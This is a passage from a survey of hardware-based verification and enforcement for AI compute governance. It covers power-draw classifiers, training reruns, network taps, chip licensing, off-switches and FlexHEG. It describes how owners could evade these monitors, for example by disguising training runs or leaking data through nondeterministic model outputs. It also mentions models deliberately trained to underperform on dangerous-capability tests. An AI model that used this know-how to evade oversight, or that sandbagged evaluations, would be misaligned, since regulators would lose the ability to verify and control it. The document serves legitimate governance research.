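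Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume the owner's software is efficient. But then an honest owner with inefficient software can't account for all its chip time and looks guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such owners technical help, which would mean sharing know-how with a possible rival.

Even a perfect count of the hardware's operations needs interpreting, because it can differ from the total given by the usual formula for training computation when nobody is hiding anything. Training software often repeats a calculation because that is faster than storing the result and fetching it again. The hardware performs these extra operations, but the formula leaves them out.

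### Counting inside the chip

A counter that the owner couldn't alter would remove the need to estimate utilisation. Ansari compares three ways to build one. Adapting the counters already in GPUs would be the cheapest option but also the weakest. The second option spreads small security circuits across the chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand of these would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be physically exposed all over its surface. The third option, FlexHEG's guarantee processor, is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

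Baker and colleagues outline workload certificates, which are meant to show which model the operations trained. Trusted software on the chip would record the code, data and model behind each result and sign the record. Because an owner might discard an incriminating certificate, the chip would also keep a running total of the certificates it had issued, and the verifier would compare that total with the number it received.

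This method would give the most direct evidence of any here, because the evidence comes from where the computation happens, but it would depend completely on the security of the owner's own chips. Even with trusted software, nobody has worked out how to reliably identify the model and data in a chip's memory if the owner has disguised them.

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's reports could try to infer how busy the chip is. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores giving a remote GPU tasks that make known demands on its processors and memory, and measuring how it responds. This could provide evidence that the chip is busy, but not of what it is computing.

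### Recognising training from power use

Workload classifiers recognise AI training from measurements such as power draw. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% for them, a figure that comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a cooperative computing cluster.

Even if that accuracy held up elsewhere, most alarms could be false. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are forbidden training, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of the forbidden jobs and 95% of the others. It would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 others, so about five in six alarms would be false. Classifiers are also too coarse to separate permitted from forbidden training, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement.

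Newer classifiers have reached slightly higher accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% using readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Using these samples, a classifier separated training from other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before.

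Both projects then tried to disguise training, a test that was still missing when Ansari was writing. Gargiulo's improved detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of four types of disguise, without having been trained on the type being tested. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to between 48% and 88% for the fourth type, until a second test brought it back to at least 98%. For Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the worst result was 43%. The high headline figures are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier would do against an owner trying to fool it.

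In Kimpson's own experiment, the verifier recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work, then raised an alarm whenever later readings looked different. This method requires no examples of forbidden work. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

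One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. A real system would need a stricter rule for raising alarms or a way to combine evidence from many chips. The test also used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not include an owner who adapts to the detector.

The recordings of permitted work are another weakness, since inspectors have to make them on the owner's hardware. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the monitor will usually raise alarms whenever that activity happens, so they will notice. In one test without recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training.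 This check exposed one kind of silent failure but missed another.

Putting a sensor on every GPU would also be a huge job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead consider a single meter on a building's electricity supply. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm.

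In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight types of disguise they tried worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also made training take 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result, which could deter an owner from a breach even if detection isn't certain. However, all the power data was synthetic, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

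A verifier can also use electricity readings to estimate how much computation was done, by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That number depends on the type of calculation, how much data moves to and from memory, and the cooling. Baker and colleagues note that temperature changes made Meta's throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day while it was training Llama 3. The same electricity reading can therefore be consistent with several different amounts of computation, and the verifier has to check which of them matches the declaration.

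### Recomputing part of a training run

Developers routinely save snapshots of a model's weights during training. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer keeps these snapshots as evidence of the training, along with the code and data used between each one and the next. The verifier picks a pair of consecutive snapshots at random and repeats the training between them, starting from the earlier one. If the result is close to the later snapshot, that part of the record is consistent.

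Checking a training run this way takes much less computation than the training itself. If a developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots, repeating 30 of the intervals between them would take about 3% of the original computation. Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Baker and colleagues cite Shavit for a useful addition, in which the chips securely log some values during training and the verifier's rerun has to reproduce them.

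The verifier has to allow a small difference in the comparison, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and sometimes on the same hardware.

A consistent record also doesn't prove that the training happened as described. A dishonest owner might construct the record afterwards or present pieces of separate runs as one. Baker and colleagues therefore want evidence that the owner could not realistically have produced the record in any other way. One safeguard is to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, with the randomness outside the owner's control. Another is to test whether each snapshot shows signs of recent training on the data used just before it, as a genuine one should.

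Researchers have done only limited testing of these safeguards. Random ordering also doesn't suit methods in which the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. The method checks only what the owner declares, so it also needs computation accounting to limit what else the chips could have done.

Recomputation also works for models in use. The verifier can take a random sample of requests, run them through the declared model and compare the answers.

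### How many checks are enough

Nobody could inspect every chip or repeat every calculation, so the verifier has to rely on random samples. If a fraction p of the chips hold evidence of a breach and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of missing all the evidence is:

P(miss) = (1 − p)^k

If 1% of chips hold evidence, the probability that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work almost as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

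If 1% of chips hold evidence of a breach, 300 checks have a 5% chance of missing it. If only 0.1% hold evidence, that chance rises to 74%, and getting it back to 5% takes about 3,000 checks. If an inspector recognises the evidence on only half the chips that hold it, the chance of missing a 1% breach with 300 checks rises from 5% to 22%.

One per cent of a 10,000-chip cluster, or 100 chips, could perform 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is far below the thresholds for frontier models, but about 20,000 times the computation that removed the safeguards in the studies of filtered models. Sampling can therefore give good assurance about a large training run but very little about a small job that removes a safeguard.

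### Recording the traffic

Chips working on the same model constantly exchange data. A network tap copies some of that traffic so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips the most informative but very hard to build, because they would have to fit into proprietary connections that carry around a terabyte a second. Taps between servers are more practical but miss what happens inside each server. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples.

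The newest systems encrypt traffic between GPUs to protect customers, so a tap would collect unreadable data unless the owner shared the keys. There is also no complete method yet for confirming from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a design that avoids some of these problems by monitoring only the connections between a data centre and the outside world. All data would enter and leave through a gateway, which would send the verifier only a hash of the data, while the owner kept the original. The verifier would then pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work. If the rerun produced the same hash, the record was genuine. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200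 such challenges would give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The gateway also has to stop the owner from sending hidden messages, for instance in the timing of data packets or the labels attached to them. It releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces the labels with random values. The owner and the verifier generate those values together, so neither can choose them. Each party also receives a copy of the gateway's signals through an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light. Each can then check the other's equipment, so they don't need a processor that both trust.

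Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that existing devices already do similar filtering at full speed and that stock exchanges use comparable equipment to record trades. This makes the design plausible, but it doesn't show that the parts would work together if the owner tried hard to defeat them.

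The costs are also estimates. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the owner 1,260 petabytes of data. At early 2026 prices, hard drives for the owner's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. This figure covers only the drives, but it assumes very wasteful storage, and better data handling could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

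The design covers data centres that answer requests from outside customers, and it requires physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists. It makes it difficult to get the results of secret computation out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Because reruns don't match exactly, an owner could hide information in the differences, at a rate Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this. The Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that does so for a large production model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

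### Keeping secrets during an inspection

This kind of checking would require an owner to declare its model weights, training data and code, which are what it most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose two ways for the verifier to test this material without getting a copy.

One method is confidential computing, in which the owner supplies the encrypted model, the verifier supplies the test, and both inspect the program that will combine them. The hardware runs that program in isolation and releases only the result, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted safety evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

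The other is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the two parties secure together. The verifier provides the machines and guards them against tampering. The owner controls the space around them and checks everything that leaves, including storage devices and electronic signals. The owner's secrets can go in, but only a small, agreed amount of information can come out.

Sensors and taps need similar limits, because a power meter with a hidden transmitter could be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs with no internet connection. Inspectors would read the devices on site, accompanied by the owner's staff, and the owner could take apart a random sample. Whether either side can trust the hardware is a separate problem.

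Hashes protect secrets only if the original data is hard to guess. A language model's vocabulary typically has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could immediately identify a single hashed token by hashing every possibility. Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, which would make guessing impractical.

Protecting secrets also conflicts with investigating properly. A fixed test with a one-word result reveals very little about the model, but it can find only what its designers anticipated. A human auditor who follows up on odd results will learn more about both a breach and the model. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors as a possible compromise, since the parties could erase their memory after the inspection.

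### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, three of which rely on people.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Requires trust in the owner's chips, which may have flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The most useful taps would require new hardware |
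| Power and other physical sensors | Computation accounting, together with partial reruns | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report a breach | The owner may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees tell inspectors | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

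The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers would miss a certain breach 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same flaw causes all of them to fail, they miss it in 20% of cases, the same as a single layer.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but some of them share weaknesses. Taps and sensors would probably both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw in the cluster could affect both. A government that can intimidate employees weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Combining technical evidence with evidence from people should be more useful than adding another sensor, because the weaknesses of each, such as a chip flaw or a workforce too loyal to report violations, have little in common.

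The layers that rely on people could also start soonest, since they need no new technology. Hundreds of people usually contribute to a frontier model. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that many employees routinely visit an office run by the verifier, so that a visit wouldn't identify a whistleblower. Employees could also check parts of their employer's declaration against what they know, and might notice a false statement even if they didn't know about the breach.

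People can also help protect the technical layers. An owner who wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers to do it, and any of them might disclose it. But this protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is training.

### Sites that nobody declared

Sensors in a declared data centre cannot detect forbidden training that happens somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures from eight proposals for international agreements by three tasks: preventing breaches at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden sites. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work, and two have no measures for finding hidden sites.

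Success at one task makes the others easier. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, hidden sites can contain only older chips. Inspectors then need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, whereas they would have to keep searching if new chips could go missing.

Hidden sites are the hardest problem, especially small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, the size of the cluster in the accounting example. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling found on a hospital or hotel. This smaller site would take about two and a half years to match the larger cluster's 90 days of work, but rules with lower limits would have to cover it. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single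 analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records could narrow the search. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how much undeclared training a country could hide if inspectors accounted for the electricity on its national grid. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that a steady load of 10 megawatts is not distinctive, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads.

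They are more confident about monitored sites, where they think a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns would be enough. Their confidence doesn't depend on every measurement being reliable, because if the evidence about a site remained doubtful, inspectors could have its chips switched off and keep checking that they stayed off.

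## Making a chip refuse unauthorised work

Switching off the chips at a monitored site requires someone who can enter the building, so it doesn't work for smuggled chips or chips in buildings that inspectors have never found. Location checks don't stop these chips either, and the CAIS Action Fund promotes this as an advantage of the checks. Other proposals would have the chip stop itself.

An order to shut down might never reach the chip, because the owner can keep it off the internet and shield it from radio signals. The main designs therefore make the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission, so blocking communication would also make it stop. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must keep holding to prevent the brakes from coming on.

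### Operating licences

Researchers at RAND and CNAS proposed the simplest version, offline licensing. The licence is a small signed file, so the owner can carry it to a chip with no internet connection. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a scheme into three parts: a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

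What the scheme meters determines which work it can limit. Counting multiply-and-add operations targets the matrix calculations that AI relies on. Counting the data that passes between chips targets jobs that use many chips at once, and measuring energy gives a rough estimate of how heavily a chip is being used.

The most detailed published design, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. The count can't be used to identify the type of work, but that isn't necessary for switching the whole chip on or off. Petrie expects this design to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of job.

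In Petrie's design, the chip goes through these steps:

1. When the chip starts, and after secure boot has checked its firmware, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
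4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation.

The signature prevents the owner from forging a licence. Naming the chip prevents a licence from unlocking any other chip, and the rising numbers prevent the owner from reusing a licence.

Licence renewal could be mostly automatic. The owner of an isolated data centre could instead email the regulator a list of chips and load the licences by hand. The application might include the owner's identity, the purpose of the work and the chips' location.

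Because the regulator can attach conditions to licence renewal, a very simple mechanism can support a complicated rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests combining licences with software that records evidence about the work. Auditors would examine the evidence, and the owner would get new licences only if they found it satisfactory. The chip would still check only a signature and a few numbers.

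The size of the allowance would determine how quickly a regulator could stop a chip. Petrie gives the example of a licence for 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about 7.7 days. In that time, 10,000 chips like those in the accounting example could perform about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a quarter of the European threshold. An owner who had saved up licences could continue for longer, so Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

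Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but the chip's memory limits how short they can be. The chip needs a record of used licences that the owner can't erase, and the best place for it on existing chips is a set of tiny fuses, each of which the chip can blow only once. Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip had 100, used one per licence and stayed in service for five years, each licence would have to last 18 days on average.

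In Petrie's alternative, the chip requests a new authorisation whenever it starts. This needs no permanent record, but the owner can't restart a chip without a reply from the regulator. Restarts are also inconvenient in the main design, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off.

Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 has the security features licensing needs, although they don't show how much protected memory is free. If so, a firmware update could add licensing to chips already in use, but those chips would still have only their current physical protection.

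### What happens when a licence expires

A chip with Petrie's firmware would stop completely. In RAND's scheme, according to Ansari, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. A training run that normally takes 90 days would then take almost 25 years.

Throttling chips to 1% of full speed would nearly stop anyone training a frontier model, but it would hinder smaller jobs less. Ten thousand chips at 1% can do as much as 100 chips at full speed. Undoing the filter on Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100. It would take 50 to 83 days on a throttled one, but a few dozen throttled chips sharing the work could finish in days.

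RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, Intel's pay-to-unlock system for processor features. The comparison is now somewhat weaker because Intel appears to have dropped the system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits already inside processors they had bought.

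Intel On Demand shows that a large chip company could ship processors with licence locks, including licences based on usage. But it locked only optional features, and it is unclear whether many customers used it. Buyers who disliked those locks would have more reason to object to a lock on the whole chip.

A throttle can slow a chip by degrees. The circuits that Ma and Forzani tested would reduce a chip's memory resources in proportion to how serious or certain the threat was. Slowing the clock worked well, but they rejected it as their main method because it slows every program on the chip. Limiting particular parts of the memory system is more selective.

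In simulation, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond at 1.4 billion cycles a second. The additions were small, at fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Nobody has built them into a real chip, but the simulation gives figures for how fast and how strongly a throttle could act, which the licensing proposals lack.

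### Off-switches spread across the chip

Firmware checks the licence in one place, so one successful attack there could let the whole chip run without a licence. A later paper by Petrie, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks all over the chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding two numbers or sending data left or right, and would stop that operation if the chip had no current licence.

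The licence check would be spread over thousands of blocks on the AI chip, each controlling some of its circuits. If any part of the chip gives wrong results, the whole computation becomes unreliable, so an attacker who wanted to use an unlicensed chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. This is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

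Each block handles its own licence. It generates a random number, which the chip passes to the authorising body through the owner. The authorising body signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, then increases its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

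Each licence is tied to a new random number, so an old licence won't work, and the block doesn't need a permanent record of the licences it has used. Each number has 128 bits. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed twice a day for five years, the chance of any given new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so the block stores no secret key for an attacker to extract.

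The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The paper rounds this up to 40,000 to cover the rest of the block. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.005 = 0.5%

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. The calculation uses the share of transistors to estimate the share of area, and it leaves out the wiring and logic that would carry random numbers and licences around the chip. The paper acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks, though small, could complicate the chip's layout.

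Licensing every block separately also creates traffic. Ten thousand 128-bit random numbers come to 160 kilobytes per chip at each renewal. (The paper's figure of about 10 kilobytes would fit a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks.) An ordinary data centre could easily handle this traffic, but the operator of an isolated one might refuse to let the numbers out, because random numbers look the same as encrypted data.

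Engineers have already published designs for the main components, including the signature circuit and small random number generators, so the 0.5% figure is good evidence that size is not an obstacle. But the paper reports no simulation or prototype of a complete block, or of a chip containing thousands of them, so there is no comparable evidence on how reliably the blocks would work or how well they would resist attack.

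### Limits on connections between chips

Another approach is to let each chip run at full speed but prevent large numbers of chips from working together. In RAND's version, called a Fixed Set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. They can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the pod. Ansari mentions a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second, which came from a BIS request for comment.

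Fast connections inside today's AI systems carry around a terabyte a second, about a thousand times as much as a gigabyte-a-second link. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. One full set of updates is then 140 gigabytes, which takes 0.14 seconds to send at a terabyte a second and 140 seconds at a gigabyte a second. Conventional training repeats this exchange at every step, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

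A connection limit can block large training runs but not small dangerous jobs. A pod of 72 chips like those in the accounting example would need 11 years to perform 10^25 FLOP by itself, but it could still serve a model to customers or carry out ordinary research. It could also do the retraining that removes a safeguard, at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, in under 15 minutes.

A pod that rejects unfamiliar chips would be awkward to repair, because chips and network equipment fail regularly in large clusters and the pod would also reject a replacement chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data and connects to no more than a set number of them. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved project or lower it later.

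Encryption might enforce this. If chips encrypted everything they sent, a new chip could join the cluster only after receiving the keys. O'Gara and colleagues expected future chips to have the necessary hardware because customers wanted it for confidential computing. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems now encrypt connections between GPUs, but the encryption is meant to keep data secret and doesn't restrict the size of a cluster.

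The most serious objection to Fixed Sets is that training over slow connections is improving. In newer methods, groups of chips work more independently and exchange much less data. According to Ansari, startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include Fixed Sets in their plan for pausing AI development, but warn that progress in distributed training makes the long-term value of Fixed Sets increasingly doubtful.

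These results don't show that anyone could train a frontier model over slow links, because ten billion parameters is far from the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 300 times as many. But a connection limit has to stay effective for as long as the chips are in use, and leading developers also want to spread training over several distant sites. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing, so for now a regulator would have to guess.

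O'Gara and colleagues expect training over slow network links to be less of a problem for licensing, because a chip needs a licence whether the chips it works with are in the same rack or on another continent.

### FlexHEG and its guarantee processor

Licences and connection limits each enforce one kind of rule. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would let the rule change after the hardware was built. It develops the idea of putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which CNAS (2024) also sketched.

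*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, so that all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor. A sealed enclosure holds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips that share a guarantee processor.

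The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, so it can apply any rule that someone can write as a program. It could require a licence only for jobs above a certain size, or refuse to work unless the chip was close to a trusted landmark. It could also encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only specified FlexHEG devices could decrypt and run them, with agreed safeguards in place. A copy made outside the scheme would then be unreadable, whereas attestation can't rule out a second, unguarded copy of a model.

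To limit the size of a training run, guarantee processors throughout the cluster would count computation and exchange signed totals over encrypted connections. They could then show that the whole run had stayed below the limit without revealing exactly how much computation it used. If the owners had also configured them to enforce the limit, the processors would stop the run when it reached the limit.

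Changes to the rules would arrive as firmware updates. Each guarantee processor could require a new update at set intervals, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived. Regular updates would also deliver security fixes. The interval is adjustable, since three months could be too long to wait in an emergency. The processor would accept only updates approved by authorised parties, which could range from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

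If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses inside it. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuits that do this separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

Whether a chip needs to destroy itself when tampered with depends on whether its owner is making a claim about past work or a promise about future work. For a claim about past work, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. But a government that made a promise about future work could keep it for years, then openly break the enclosures and use the chips however it liked. Traces would not stop a government that no longer cared about being caught, whereas self-destruction would leave it without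 working chips.

### Which versions could come first

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions. Software on a server's main processor and new firmware in existing components would be the quickest, but both depend on the limited security of hardware already in use. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software of this kind to provide a credible record of a model's training.

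Add-on hardware would take longer. One promising option is to replace the network card, which connects an AI chip to other machines, with a card that contains a guarantee processor. The processor would have direct access to the data going in and out of the chip, so it would not have to rely on the chip's own reports. Another company might be able to build the card without the chip maker's help. But an attacker could find it easier to separate an added component from the chip than a built-in one.

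Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board would give the best security, but would take the chip maker years. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures power from outside a chip, but controlling what the chip does would require much more than measurement.

Their goal of a system ready for large-scale use by 2027 now looks very ambitious. In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype, and found no published answer to how much passing all of a chip's data through another processor would reduce performance. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, although they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

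### When a chip stops by mistake

A fault in any mechanism that can refuse forbidden work can also make it refuse permitted work. In a large training run the chips work in step, so one that stops can hold up thousands of others until the operator replaces it or restarts the job. If each of 10,000 chips stopped by mistake once in ten years, the cluster would have nearly three false stops a day.

The large number of blocks in an embedded off-switch would frustrate an attacker, but it also provides more places for a fault. If one faulty block were enough to spoil a chip's results, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would be unusable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* expects manufacturers to manage this with the methods they already use for other circuits. That is reasonable, but they would have to make each block extremely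 reliable.

A failure at the licensing authority could be worse, because it might affect every chip at once. The paper proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency backups. But a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, a cluster of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 100 million new licences before it could resume full operation.

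With FlexHEG, the operator can correct a mistaken rule check but might permanently lose a chip to a false tampering alarm. If each enclosure held one chip and raised a false alarm once a century on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose 100 a year, or 5% over five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate about 5% in extra costs to satisfy a regulation, and 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances. Even this low rate of false alarms could therefore use up all the extra cost developers would accept. Turning off the destructive response to tampering would avoid these losses but weaken promises about future use.

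| Design | What it can refuse | Does it need new chips? | Effect of a false stop | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | All work on an unlicensed chip, or all but 1% of normal performance in RAND's scheme | Perhaps not, if existing chips have the right security features | The chip halts or slows until it gets a valid licence | Could build on existing security hardware; Ansari thinks resisting strong adversaries needs more research |
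| Embedded off-switches | Essential operations throughout an unlicensed chip | Yes | One faulty block could make the chip unusable | Paper design with no reported simulation or prototype |
| Fixed Set | Fast communication with chips outside the pod | Yes, for limits built into chips | Chips lose contact with each other, or the pod rejects a legitimate replacement | Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative |
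| FlexHEG | Any work that breaks a rule its processor can check | Not for early firmware or add-on versions; yes for the most secure version | A job stops; a false tampering alarm may destroy the chip | No working prototype of the full system |

Offline licensing is the easiest of these to introduce, but it treats all types of work the same. FlexHEG could be far more selective, but it has the most parts still to build. Offline licensing would probably be enough for a government that mainly wants to make smuggled chips useless. An agreement that allowed ordinary commercial AI and restricted only certain training runs would need either something like FlexHEG or licences backed by thorough inspections.

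### Why a computation limit can't judge safety

If a group of countries solved all of these engineering problems and set a limit of 10^25 FLOP that no owner could get round, their chips would stop every training run that reached it, even one for a harmless weather model. A run that ended at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would finish normally, whatever the model had learned.

Al Ramiah and colleagues still prefer computation to capability tests as the trigger for a pause, because people can test only for dangers they have thought of. To account for improving methods, they suggest letting a panel of experts lower the computation limit when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models needed. Chips with updatable rules could apply the new limit quickly, but how good that limit was would depend on the panel and the tests.

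The count can also miss much of the computation behind a model. Ansari lists several ways this can happen, including distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. The new model may gain abilities that took an enormous amount of computation to produce, but the chips that train it count only the computation they perform. Developers can also enlarge a model after its initial training and continue training it.

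A more capable mechanism could run a safety test itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices could require periodic tests during training and refuse to continue if the model's score on dangerous capabilities exceeded a threshold. The hardware could then prove which test had run and enforce the threshold.

The chip would still be comparing a score with a number, and the score might be misleading because a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the dangerous ability. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. They think FlexHEG could plausibly verify that no such training had taken place, but they also think it would be very hard to do this without exposing the developer's methods.

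## Testing whether the hardware can be trusted

A computation limit or safety test that runs on a chip provides little assurance if the chip is faulty or compromised. The party relying on it, the verifier, usually had no part in making the chip and can't see inside it. Before accepting the chip's evidence, the verifier needs to know that the published design has no hidden functions or serious mistakes, that the factory built that design, that nobody else holds the chip's secret keys, and that the firmware is the approved version. The enclosure must keep the owner out, or at least show if someone has opened it, and the verifier's own equipment must also be trustworthy.

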